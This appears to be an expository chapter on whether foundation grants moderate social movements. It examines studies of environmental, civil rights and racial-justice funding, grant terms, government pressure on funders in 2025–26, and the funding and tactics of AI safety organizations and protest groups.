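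Even a good panel can mislead about whether a grant changed a group's tactics. A foundation may fund a group that was about to change anyway, as MAYO was when it began planning a political party. Or a tenants' group might give up rent strikes in March because it intends to apply for a grant in June. When the money arrives in December, the foundation appears to have chosen a group that was already moderate, even though the prospect of a grant changed the group's tactics.

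Ideally, a foundation would choose by lottery among similar applicants, and a researcher would record what the winners and losers did over the next several years, including any that closed. Since only chance would separate the two groups, a large and lasting difference in their tactics would probably be due to the grants. But a lottery would miss the effect of seeking money, since winners and losers alike might have given up rent strikes before applying to improve their chances. It would also miss groups that exist only because a patron founded them. Few foundations would agree to a lottery, since choosing grantees is a large part of a program officer's job.

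### Which environmental groups get grants

The most extensive evidence on selection comes from the environmental movement. In *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement*, Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues (2017) combined records of foundation grants from 1961 to 2000 with a comprehensive inventory of the environmental organizations active in those years, which made it possible to identify the groups that foundations passed over. Foundations favored groups that avoided protest, were older, were based in the Northeast or held a conventional view of environmental problems. These results are similar to those of an earlier study of civil rights funding by J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert.

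More than half of the money went to the top 20 recipients, and about a third of those had been leading recipients for decades. Groups with alternative views received just over 5 percent of the grants in 2000. Most of these were environmental justice groups, which work on pollution and other hazards in poor and minority communities.

Age and location are the clearest signs of selection. A grant cannot change the year a group started, and it seldom moves a group's office, although MALDEF did leave Texas on Ford's recommendation. Even age is imperfect evidence, because grants help groups last longer. The finding about protest is more ambiguous, because if a group had foundation money for thirty years, its quiet tactics in 1995 could be partly a result of its grants in 1975. For some of the best-known recipients, however, selection or founding seems the more likely explanation. EDF and NRDC relied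 on lawsuits from the beginning, so they had no disruptive tactics to give up.

Some of the selection happens before anyone at a foundation reads a proposal. The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that many foundations fund only groups registered as 501(c)(3) organizations or the equivalent, which excludes movement groups that have chosen to stay informal. Most people who make decisions at foundations come from advocacy, law or philanthropy rather than grassroots organizing, and may prefer the methods they know. These rules and habits can favor groups that don't protest even if no one at the foundation dislikes protest.

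Ramirez, Baptista and colleagues studied why so few grassroots environmental justice groups get foundation support. None of the 14 foundations they interviewed had a formal definition of such a group, so the measured share of money going to environmental justice depends partly on who does the counting. They also identified problems of access, capacity, racism and ideology. A small group might lose a grant to a large one because it has no grant writer rather than because of its tactics, and researchers who did not account for capacity could mistake this for a bias against protest.

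Funders can also change what they select for. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change*, Justin Guay, a climate program officer at the Packard Foundation, said that funders had been "too technocratic, too top down, and, quite frankly, politically naïve". The article reports that foundations appeared to be putting more money into movement building as a result.

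The conservative Capital Research Center argues that some funders now prefer groups that protest. It singles out the Marguerite Casey Foundation, and says that pictures of protesters with megaphones on a group's website correlate closely with getting money from Ford. This would be the opposite of the selection that Jenkins and his coauthors found. But a list of grantees with militant websites does not show how many militant groups applied and were rejected. A group can also post such pictures to please a funder without organizing protests.

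### Government money and political activity

A foundation could choose fairly moderate groups and also make them more moderate. *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz 2004) is one of the most careful tests of whether outside money changes organizations. It examined the effect of government grants and contracts on organizations whose main purpose was not political, such as churches and social service agencies.

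It was reasonable to expect the money to discourage these organizations from political activity. During the civil rights movement, some of Chicago's major Black churches were relatively passive, which one scholar attributed to their dependence on Mayor Richard Daley's patronage. In a national survey in 2000, 68 percent of nonprofit executives wrongly believed that their organizations could not lobby if they took government money. One organization for children with intellectual disabilities split in two so that one half could engage in politics while the other kept the state contracts.

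But government money also gives a group something to lobby for. When nonprofits in San Francisco wanted more funding, they filled a legislative chamber with hundreds of elderly or disabled clients. It is also harder for officials to punish a group for speaking out when few others can provide the same service.

Chaves and colleagues used a 1998 survey of 1,236 religious congregations across the United States and a study that followed 229 nonprofits in Minneapolis and St. Paul from 1980 to 1994, when 156 remained. In both samples, organizations with government money were more politically active than those without it.

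| Organizations and activity | With government money | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Congregations that helped organize or took part in a demonstration or march, 1998 | 31% | 9% |
| Congregations that did at least one of eight political activities, 1998 | 59% | 41% |
| Twin Cities nonprofits that lobbied, 1980–84 | 35% | 13% |
| Twin Cities nonprofits that lobbied, 1984–88 | 33% | 16% |
| Twin Cities nonprofits that lobbied, 1988–92 | 25% | 20% |
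| Twin Cities nonprofits that lobbied, 1992–94 | 40% | 17% |

These differences could reflect the kind of organization that seeks government money. A church that runs a food bank and invites outside speakers may be more likely both to apply for a grant and to join a march. Chaves and colleagues controlled for a scale of community involvement, along with size, religious tradition, racial composition and other characteristics. Congregations with government money still had about three and a half times the odds of joining a demonstration or march. All eight estimates for congregations were positive, and four were statistically significant.

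The Twin Cities sample is the stronger test of cause and effect because it followed the same organizations over time. Of its twelve estimates of how government money affected later lobbying, three were positive and statistically significant, and nine were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Two of the three significant estimates came from the first period, for which there was no record of earlier lobbying to control for.

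The Twin Cities results that could not be distinguished from zero are also imprecise. The figures for 1988 to 1992 are compatible with government money having cut the odds of lobbying by about three quarters or having doubled them. The agreement between the two samples is more persuasive than any single estimate. Chaves and colleagues also checked whether lobbying had instead brought in the government money, and found clear signs of this in only 5 of 24 tests.

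These results may not apply to foundations, because a nonprofit can lobby a legislature to protect its contract but has no similar way to pressure the Ford Foundation. The congregations also depended very little on government, since only seven got more than 10 percent of their income from it. The evidence on government money is also mixed. Among NGOs in the European Union's register of lobbyists, those that got a larger share of their budgets from governments spent less on lobbying.

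An increase in lobbying would not contradict the channeling thesis, because lobbying is an institutional tactic. The result for marches is harder to reconcile with the thesis, but it comes from a single survey of congregations, so it cannot show whether they marched more or less after getting the money.

### Staff-run groups and membership groups

Outside money could also moderate a movement by helping staff-run groups crowd out groups with members. Walker and colleagues tested this with directory listings for 4,832 national public affairs organizations. From 1968 to 1998, between 59 and 69 percent of them had members. The share without members was highest in 1968, before most of the Ford-supported public interest law firms opened.

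More than 96 percent of the organizations also kept the same structure throughout the period, either with members or without. Slightly under 2 percent stopped having individual members, and about the same share started having them. Grants therefore seldom turned a membership organization into a staff-run one. The directory would not show subtler changes, though, such as members who used to meet every month now only mailing in checks.

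Walker and colleagues then used yearly figures from 1965 to 1997 to test whether having many nonmembership groups discouraged people from starting membership groups. In the peace and human rights movements, having more nonmembership groups was associated with more new membership groups. They found slight evidence of competition among women's groups, but only before 1978.

These estimates are implausibly large. They imply that if the peace movement had 30 groups without members, adding one more would be followed by about 27 percent more new membership groups the next year. The analysis had only 33 yearly observations and eight closely related variables for each movement, so its results are more useful for ruling out widespread displacement than for measuring how much one kind of group helps the other.

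The study also measured federal spending and household income, not foundation grants. It counted organizations, so a small group had the same weight as a large one. The median budget was about $319,000 for groups without members and $100,000 for groups with only individual members. Membership groups could therefore keep their share of the organizations while having much less of the money.

Staff-run groups can still increase participation. The Industrial Areas Foundation, despite its name, organizes communities rather than making grants. It has no individual members, but its staff help create local organizations that do. A grant to such a group could lead to more protest, but a researcher who looked only at what the grantee did under its own name would miss it.

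### Racial justice grants after 2020

The murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020 led to protests across the United States and a large increase in donations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Warping Effects of Philanthropy* reported that billions of dollars had begun going to organizations working for racial equity. The Bridgespan Group, which advises foundations, said funders were increasingly asking whether philanthropy had a place in building movements.

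The new money for racial equity did not necessarily go to the protest organizers, because racial equity work also includes scholarships, business loans and research. According to Devex's *Should Philanthropic Organizations Partner With Social Movements*, only 10 percent of the money US grantmakers gave in 2021 went to advocacy, and much advocacy involves no protest.

Critics soon warned that the grants would tame the movement. *Philanthropy Is Once Again Undermining Racial Justice Movements*, an opinion piece in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, relies on the histories of the NAACP and the California farmworkers. According to the piece, Cesar Chavez began seeking foundation money because he feared that grants to moderate farmworker groups would water down the movement's agenda. His agreements with funders, including Ford and the Field Foundation, ultimately led him away from organizing and toward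 services for farmworkers' families. He accepted terms that ruled out pressure on the "economic sphere", which meant the growers.

The Chavez case is a better example than most of grants moderating a movement, because his movement had organized strikes and the grant terms excluded that kind of pressure. But the article also mentions administrative work and other problems in the movement, so the grants were not the only possible cause. Neither history shows what happened to groups that received grants in 2020.

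The rise in grants alone cannot show what effect they had, because the money followed the protests, as much of it did in the 1960s. A better test would compare groups that got new grants with groups that were equally active in the summer of 2020 but got none. Even then, donors may have chosen groups that were already turning to policy work.

Changes in the terms of existing grants could provide another test. The Johnson Center's *The Growth of Social Justice Funding and the Risk of Movement Capture* describes how hundreds of foundations and charities pledged during the pandemic to loosen or remove restrictions on current grants. The pledge was a response to COVID-19, not to what any racial justice group had done. If restrictions had been keeping grantees from protesting, grantees whose funders signed the pledge should have protested more afterward than other grantees. But the foundations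 that signed may already have been more tolerant of protest.

### When funders withdraw

Researchers can learn more from a funding shock, in which a group gains or loses money for reasons unrelated to its own behavior. The NAACP lost money this way when the Depression kept the Garland Fund from paying most of its pledge, and the NAACP continued to bring school cases. But one organization can't establish a general pattern, and the Depression affected much more than the Fund's investments.

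A political threat to funders could produce a larger shock. In June 2025, another opinion piece in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *My Grandfather Showed Me Why Protest Is Essential*, argued that grantmakers were acting out of fear and that this was hurting frontline groups. That November, the Chronicle reported that the White House had announced plans to prosecute organizations that fund groups that organize protests. Foundation leaders were trying to work out when they might be liable and whether they could lose their tax exemptions.

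If groups protested more after foundations stopped funding them, this would suggest that the grants had been holding them back. If they protested less, the grants had probably been helping to pay for protest. But funders would probably drop the most confrontational groups first, and the threat of prosecution could also frighten the groups themselves. It would help to find foundations that cut every grantee's funding by the same percentage, because then a group's loss would not depend on its tactics.

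A new law or threat can be used to test the effect of money only if it changes groups' funding, and not all do. Between 2000 and 2012, for example, foreign governments' restrictions on outside money rarely led to a significant drop in the number of grants from US foundations. A researcher who assumed the money had stopped might find no change in a group's tactics only because its funding had not changed.

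### Applicants who almost got a grant

Foundations that score proposals already have the records for a test that is close to a lottery. If a foundation receives 200 proposals and funds the 60 with the highest scores, the applicants ranked 41st to 60th get money and those ranked 61st to 80th do not, although the two groups probably differ little.

If 8 of the 20 rejected groups protest over the next two years and only 4 of the 20 funded groups do, the difference could easily be due to chance, though it may also mean the grants cut protest in half. A researcher would need about 80 groups on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of this size, which would probably mean combining several foundations' files. Some rejected groups would also find money elsewhere, so the comparison would understate the effect of having a grant.

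A less expensive method is to ask activists directly how funding affects them. *Donor Assistance in the Transparency and Accountability Movement* (2019), from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), examined whether foreign funding and training helped movements against corruption or burdened them with bureaucracy and limits on their tactics. USIP's *Five Things You Need to Know About Foreign Funding for Social Movements*, which is based on dozens of interviews in Kenya, Nigeria and elsewhere, reports that many activists considered outside support critical, but that its conditions could change their goals and tactics. An organizer may know why her group canceled a march, which a survey of tactics would not record, but she may also blame a funder for a decision the group would have made anyway.

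| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing groups with and without grants at one time | Which kinds of groups have grants | Whether they were like that before they got the money |
| Following groups over several years | Whether grantees changed more than other groups | Whether the grantees were about to change anyway |
| Funding shock | What groups do when money comes or goes for outside reasons | The effect of the money, if the same event also affected the groups directly |
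| Near-miss applicants | The effect of a grant on groups close to the cutoff | The effect on groups that changed before applying or never applied |
| Yearly counts of organizations | Whether one kind of group grows as another shrinks | Whether a particular grant changed a particular group |
| Interviews | How a funder's wishes entered a decision | How often this happens, or what the group would have done otherwise |

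## Grant terms that protect a grantee's independence

A foundation can write its grants so that a recipient has less to fear from displeasing it. W. E. B. Du Bois wanted something like this in 1918 when he asked for block grants, and Charles Garland told his fund's directors not to control recipients at all. Since 2020, MacKenzie Scott has given away billions of dollars with almost no conditions. Researchers who surveyed the recipients found that the gifts made them financially stronger, but did not determine whether the recipients changed their tactics.

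### Freedom to spend and time to plan

General operating support lets a grantee change its plans without asking the funder. If a rent strike breaks out, a group with general support can send its staff to help the strikers, while a group with a project grant to train 200 tenants still has to train them. General support also gives a group less reason to prefer work it can count. The funder gives up some control, however, and can't easily tell its trustees what their money bought. One foundation leader who could make few unrestricted grants told researchers about adding 30 percent for overhead to every project grant instead.

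Most foundations give some general support, but often not much. In a 2011 survey of 755 foundations, 83 percent gave some, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *General Operating Support Remains Flat, Study Finds* (2012). The median share of their budgets going to general support was 20 percent, the same as in 2008.

General support does not help much if the grant lasts only a year, because the group must soon ask for another. A longer commitment or a reserve gives it more time. The environmental group described earlier spends $1 million a year, gets $600,000 of it from one foundation and has $250,000 in reserves. If its grant lasts one year and it then quarrels with the foundation and gets no new grants, its reserves can replace the foundation's money for only five months.

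| What the foundation gave | Cost to the foundation | How long the group could keep all ten staff after the quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| A one-year grant | $600,000 | 5 months |
| A one-year grant and $350,000 for reserves | $950,000 | 12 months |
| A five-year commitment | $3 million over five years | 4 years and 5 months |
| An endowment from which the group spends 5 percent a year | $12 million at once | Indefinitely, if the investments hold up |

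An endowment protects the group best, but it costs the foundation as much as twenty years of annual grants. The foundation also can't get the money back if the group declines or takes up work the foundation dislikes. A five-year commitment is cheaper, but the foundation has to keep paying even if its investments fall. The Garland Fund broke its pledge to the NAACP because its investments fell.

The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research group that also advises foundations, surveyed 168 foundation chief executives, 105 program officers and 212 nonprofit leaders for a 2020 study, according to NCFP's *New Attitudes, Old Practices*. It found that foundation leaders agreed multi-year general support was important, but many foundations gave none and the rest gave it to only a small share of their grantees. The usual explanation was that such support did not fit the foundation's approach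 or had never been a priority.

### Spreading the decision among more people

A group can also limit how much it takes from any one funder. In 1969, Congress set such a limit at a quarter of total support for groups that register voters with foundation money. If the environmental group adopted the same limit and kept its $400,000 in other income, it could accept only about $133,000 from its main foundation. Most of the burden would therefore fall on the grantee, which would have to find new donors or shrink by almost half.

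In a pooled fund, several foundations combine their money and decide together how to spend it. A nervous foundation can't cut off a grantee on its own, and the grantee writes one application instead of several. But pooling can turn several independent decisions into one. When the Civil Marriage Collaborative halved the number of states it funded, groups in the states it dropped risked losing several funders at once.

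Re-granting bodies take money from foundations and pass it on to groups they choose themselves. Ford's money reached the militants of MAYO in this way. The New Venture Fund, one of the largest such bodies, paid out $329.5 million in grants in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch. InfluenceWatch also cites critics who call the fund a "dark money" organization because donors can use it to give anonymously. A grantee can't tailor its work to please a donor it can't identify, but the public can't identify the donor either. The grantee may also come to depend on the re-granting body as much as it once depended on a foundation.

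Some funds, such as the Haymarket People's Fund in Boston, let community activists rather than donors choose the grantees. Haymarket has given money to nearly every major social justice organization in New England since 1974, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How the Haymarket People’s Fund Backs Social Justice in New England*. Funding Exchange's *Change Not Charity* is a history of a national network of similar funds. The network started in 1979 and decided to close at the end of 2012.

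Donors who let activist panels award grants give up their say over who gets the money, and the panels usually have little to give. Haymarket made $1.8 million in grants to 164 groups in 2025, according to Impala's *Haymarket People's Fund Inc*. The average grant was about $11,000, which is too little to pay an organizer's salary, so a group that lost its grant wouldn't have to lay off an organizer.

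Haymarket itself still needs large donors, so the panel protects grantees from those donors' opinions only as long as the donors keep giving. Grantable's *Haymarket People's Fund Inc* lists $6.0 million in grants to it from 39 funders between 2020 and 2025. Three of those funders gave more than half the money, including the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which made a single grant of $1 million. In 2019 the Ford Foundation gave Haymarket $27,060 to evaluate its method of choosing grantees.

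Activists on a panel also have their own politics. The sociologist Susan Ostrander studied Haymarket from the inside for her 1995 book *Money for Change* and described its struggles over race and over how to run the fund. Haymarket describes itself as "anti-racist and multi-cultural" and supports groups that address the root causes of injustice, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropist Resource Directory*. A tenants' group that just wants its landlord to fix the heating may learn to describe its work in those terms, much as other groups learn the language of a large foundation. The group would then be under pressure to become more radical, or at least to sound more radical.

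In "Buying an Activist Identity" (1998), Ira Silver studied the Crossroads Fund, a similar organization in Chicago. He argued that wealthy donors who gave up control of their money could come to see themselves as activists, while their giving still helped reproduce class differences. For a more recent master's thesis, Guedes examined nine radical European foundations and interviewed people at 14 organizations they funded. Grantees tended to have closer and more honest relations with these funders, though tensions remained. A grantee that can be honest with a funder has less need to guess what the funder wants, but interviews at 14 organizations can't show whether the grantees also became bolder.

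### Money that can pay for lobbying

General support can pay for lobbying that a foundation may not fund directly. Under a 1976 law, a charity can choose a dollar limit on lobbying based on how much it spends. With a budget of $1 million, the environmental group could spend $175,000 a year on lobbying, including up to $43,750 on asking the public to contact legislators.

A foundation can also support a project that includes some lobbying, as long as its grant is no larger than the cost of the non-lobbying work. If a campaign costs $100,000 and $20,000 of that is for lobbying, the foundation can give up to $80,000. A donor who wants to pay for more lobbying can give to a 501(c)(4) organization.

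More money for lobbying would not make a group less moderate, as the channeling thesis uses the term, and could draw staff away from protest if lobbying brings quicker results.

### What Scott's recipients did

*Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) reports the last part of CEP's three-year study of Scott's gifts. She had given more than $19 billion to more than 2,000 organizations in five years. The median gift to the organizations surveyed was $5 million, equal to 77 percent of the recipient's budget the year before. The median grant from the larger foundations in CEP's records was $123,000.

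Fortune (2022) reported that the first survey drew 277 replies from more than 700 recipients, and that 73 percent of those who replied were hiring more staff. CEP sent the second survey to 1,545 recipients, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fears That Charities Can’t Handle MacKenzie Scott Donations Are Unfounded, Study Finds* (2023) reports that recipients described few problems. In the third survey, 813 of 1,910 recipients (43 percent) replied.

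Most recipients were careful with the money. By mid-2024, those that got a gift in 2020 had spent a median of 60 percent of it. Over half of all recipients had put or planned to put some of the money into reserves, and 23 percent into an endowment. Tax filings show that the median recipient's expenses grew by nearly 50 percent within two years of the gift, compared with about 25 percent at organizations of similar size and purpose. The recipients also had about twice as many months of expenses in reserve.

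Scott's staff looked for groups with stable finances and experienced leaders, so the recipients might have grown faster than the comparison groups anyway. The researchers also had two years of later filings for only 512 recipients, about half as many as they had for the year before the gift. Still, a gift worth most of a year's budget would likely increase reserves, and selection alone would probably not explain the difference. CEP had itself received $10 million from Scott, though other donors paid for the study.

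The survey has a little evidence on independence. After receiving Scott's money, 10 percent of recipients turned down at least one grant that did not fit their values and strategy, and 4 percent turned one down because it was restricted. About half said the gift had let them take risks they would not otherwise have considered, mostly by starting new programs. But Smith Arrillaga and colleagues do not report how many comparison groups refused grants or took similar risks.

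The reported results don't count protests, strikes or lawsuits. Twenty-seven percent of recipients said they had spent money on "advocacy efforts" or planned to, but this could mean anything from a policy paper to a march. Over half of the recipients provided direct services, such as health care or food, and may never have considered a disruptive protest. The study therefore shows that unrestricted gifts relieve financial pressure on organizations, but not that this makes them less moderate. CEP could find out whether it does by asking the recipients and the comparison groups what tactics they used each year.

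Scott's method removes one reason for grantees to be cautious. Many recipients did not know she was considering them, so they could not have canceled a protest to please her, and a one-time gift leaves no renewal to lose. But they could still hope for a second gift, and 7 percent had heard from another funder that it was ending its support because of Scott's money. A new group with no accounts or track record would have had little chance under her criteria. The Olin Foundation also chose people it trusted and then gave them freedom, which did not make them any less conservative.

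Other foundations have been slow to follow Scott. Of the 243 foundation leaders who answered CEP's survey, 52 percent thought their foundation should make more large, multi-year, unrestricted grants, but only 7 percent said Scott had influenced their own giving much. Those who wanted to make more of these grants often cited a lack of money or the risk of committing funds in advance. Most of the 243 leaders worried that recipients would suddenly lose income when the money ran out, though only 7 percent of recipients expected a lot of difficulty covering continuing costs.

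### When the funder is under threat

All these terms are designed for cases where the danger to a grantee comes from its funder, but in 2025 and 2026 the federal government threatened the funders. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the IRS to ensure that no tax-exempt organization was financing political violence, directly or indirectly. That December, Attorney General Pam Bondi told law enforcement to map the financial sponsors of what she called "Antifa-aligned extremists", according to a letter from senators published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026).

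Talking Points Memo's *A Peek at What We Still Don’t Know* summarizes a New York Times report on an internal IRS memo. According to the report, the IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations of left-wing groups between March and July 2026 and referred at least four tax-exempt groups for possible audits. IRS officials had also examined the payment records of people arrested at protests outside an immigration detention center in Newark, and had looked at businesses they thought might be funding the protests. Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026) notes that the pages the Times saw did not name the targets, and that nobody outside the government knew where the investigations stood.

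Dorgan (2026) reports in *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’* that a House committee subpoenaed two left-wing organizations over money from the network of one donor, Neville Roy Singham.

The best-known target was the Open Society Foundations, founded by the financier George Soros. It responded by pledging $300 million over five years for democratic rights and economic security in the United States, as Associated Press' *George Soros’ foundations pledge $300M for US democracy amid attacks on nonprofits* (2026) reports. It set aside the first $20 million for institutional tactics: lawsuits, the defense of nonprofits and tracking government corruption. Its previous strategy had included five-year grants to community groups led by women and people of color. The MacArthur Foundation pledged $100 million over two years, partly for voting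 and civil rights, while the Ford Foundation emphasized that it funded nonpartisan work "across the political spectrum".

Many less prominent foundations loosened their terms. In August and September 2025, Buteau, Smith Arrillaga and colleagues surveyed foundations that gave at least $5 million a year and nonprofits funded by such foundations for *A Sector in Crisis* (2026). They received responses from 227 foundations (a 30 percent response rate) and 408 nonprofits (46 percent). Because of the federal government's actions, 64 percent of the foundations had made emergency grants, 42 percent had increased unrestricted grants and 28 percent had made more multi-year grants. Only 9 percent of foundation leaders saw a significant risk to their foundation's freedom to operate.

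Grantees became more cautious anyway. Forty percent of the nonprofits had changed how they described their work in public, and 15 percent had moved away from certain kinds of work. One organization for women and girls sometimes wrote "youth" or "community" instead. Some of the pressure came through funders. About half of the 27 nonprofit leaders interviewed mentioned the need to change language about diversity on their websites or in grant proposals, and one said a funder had marked up a proposal "like a fifth grade paper". A foundation leader complained that other funders were moving toward "so-called noncontroversial areas of work".

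These figures do not show that looser terms failed, because Buteau and colleagues do not say whether groups with unrestricted grants changed their language less than others. A group may also fear the government more than its funder, in which case no grant agreement would reassure it.

In a February 2026 CEP survey, almost 60 percent of nonprofit leaders said foundation grants had become harder to get. The Conrad N. Hilton Foundation's *Listening to Nonprofit Leaders* reports that 380 of 887 leaders responded. According to JBizNews, more than 40 percent had lost some foundation funding since January 2025. Funding could become scarcer even as many foundations gave more, because federal cuts had led more groups to seek grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Are Funders Doing Enough to Help Beleaguered Nonprofits?* (2025) reports that 87 percent of foundations had seen demand rise.

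An endowment or reserve protects a grantee better than a promise of annual payments if the government shuts down its funder, because the grantee already has the money, while the promise may become worthless. Having many funders helps less than usual, because one government policy can frighten all of them at once.

Even money in the bank can't protect a group's tax exemption. Mondaq's *Knock-Knock*, by a former IRS fraud counsel, advises exempt organizations to keep a master log of their board minutes, grant agreements and accounts in case investigators call. Keeping such a log, like the paperwork Congress required in 1969, is hardest for small informal groups. In November 2026, Common Dreams' *Trump Weighing Executive Order to Label Disliked Nonprofits as ‘Terrorist’ Groups* cited a Wall Street Journal report that Trump was considering an order to suspend some nonprofits' exemptions immediately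 by linking them to terrorism. He would rely on a 2003 law that limits their ability to challenge the decision and lets the government bypass the usual IRS investigation and appeals.

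## AI safety organizations and the channeling thesis, 2015 to 2026

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, especially through systems too capable for people to control. Some researchers test whether AI models deceive their users. Policy groups advise governments and lobby for laws, and a few small groups protest outside company offices, sometimes to demand a pause in AI development. For several years, people in the field have argued about whether its funders favor research over politics and whether one of them has become too important.

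### One large funder

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. An informal tally of AI safety funders from mid-2026 gives these figures, many of them guesses from public information:

| Funder | Grants in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
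|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Six smaller funders | 29 | 50 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will supply about 56 percent in 2026. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a lower total for 2025, with $351 million committed to technical safety, security and training, up from $168 million in 2024. The $351 million would make its share about 70 percent, and the tally may include policy grants that this figure leaves out.

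The 2026 figures are much less certain. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. Coefficient Giving then committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025, and now expects to pass $1 billion. The estimate for Longview doubles its first-half growth. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess based on $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give $1 billion to all causes. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving's expected share would be 65 percent.

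Multi-year commitments also overstate what groups can spend in a year. Coefficient Giving recently approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, a third of that amount.

The tally counts some money twice, because Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes its own grants. It also leaves out spending by governments, by most individual donors, and by AI companies on their own safety teams. The most important omission may be the Future of Life Institute, which received $665 million from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin and has funded campaigners. Coefficient Giving's share of the money for advocacy could therefore be quite different from its share of the total.

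A funder's share of a group's income matters more for resource dependence than its share of the field's total funding. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, wrote in January 2025 that many AI safety groups got roughly 80 percent of their budgets from Good Ventures. Other groups have more choice of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters of the research group FAR.AI.

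### Grants before protests

Civil rights protests increased before most of the outside money arrived, whereas in AI safety the money came first. Coefficient Giving says it "jumpstarted" the field from 2015, seven years before the launch of ChatGPT. This is a funder's account of its own success, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had been working on the problem since the 2000s. But in 2015 there was no mass movement against dangerous AI for a funder to moderate.

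In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. This was the closest thing in those years to a protest over the danger of AI, though the employees were objecting to military work. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) includes the petition among its cases of people challenging AI systems, along with the Future of Life Institute's later open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Most of the groups that now protest over the danger of AI formed after ChatGPT was released.

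Funding grew fastest after those protests began, as both the co-optation and channeling views predict. Coefficient Giving attributes the increase to rapid progress in AI, the prospect of new donors and its own faster decisions. Its explanation is believable because the protests have been so small. Police have arrested a handful of people at AI companies' offices, compared with thousands of civil rights demonstrators in the summer of 1963 alone.

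Patron creation fits the field's history better. In 2019 Coefficient Giving granted $250,000 to a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The project became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each. MATS reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. As with the Yale students behind NRDC, the students had the idea and a patron helped turn it into an institution.

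Coefficient Giving has since become more active in starting organizations. It approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute. Through a program called Project Tailwind, it is looking for people to found more. In his letter, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, warns that this approach risks fitting grantees into a funder's vision "almost like subcontractors".

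### Seven groups

The seven groups in this table cover the range of tactics, but they are not a random sample. The table lists the earliest or most important funders that are publicly known.

| Group | Founder or leader | Known funder | Legal form | Main tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Students linked to a Stanford initiative | Coefficient Giving, from 2019 | 501(c)(3) | Training researchers |
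| Resolution | Geoffrey Irving | Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Unclear | Technical research |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Brad Carson, a former congressman | Coefficient Giving, 2024 | 501(c)(4) with a 501(c)(3) arm | Lobbying |
| Center for AI Policy (closed in 2025) | Jason Green-Lowe | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 501(c)(4) | Lobbying |
| PauseAI US | Holly Elmore | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 501(c)(3) | Lawful protest and lobbying |
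| PauseAI | Joep Meindertsma | Donations from the public | Dutch charity | Lawful protest, leafleting and lobbying workshops |
| Stop AI | Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter | No known foundation | Loosely organized group | Blockades and hunger strikes |

Stop AI, the only group in the table that relies on disruptive tactics, is also the only one outside the usual legal forms for charities and campaigns. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* describes one protest at which Reichstadter chained the front doors of OpenAI's offices shut and sat in front of them with other activists. The offices were closed that Saturday, so the blockade did little to disrupt the company. In September 2025 Reichstadter was one of three people on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over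 AI*.

The lack of a grant is weak evidence that foundations rejected Stop AI, because the group may never have applied. Foundations also could not legally have paid for its blockades.

Kirchner and Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI but wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects. "I kicked them out," Elmore says in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The split seems to have come from a disagreement among activists rather than a funder's demand, although a charity that organized illegal blockades would also have risked its tax exemption.

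PauseAI US rejected lawbreaking but still struggled to secure funding. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Elmore (2024) wrote that the group had received several early grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund but nothing in its main round. The group had only enough money to last until the end of the year. It continued to call for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development, so losing a likely grant did not make it more moderate, at least not immediately.

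PauseAI US (2024) argued in its appeal for donations that most of its benefit would come from making "more moderate AI Safety measures more possible", which is the radical flank effect. The effect could also be harmful. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people there. After an attack at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in spring 2026, PauseAI and Stop AI both faced questions, although they had condemned violence after the November threat. A researcher could check whether lobbying groups gained or lost donations after each incident.

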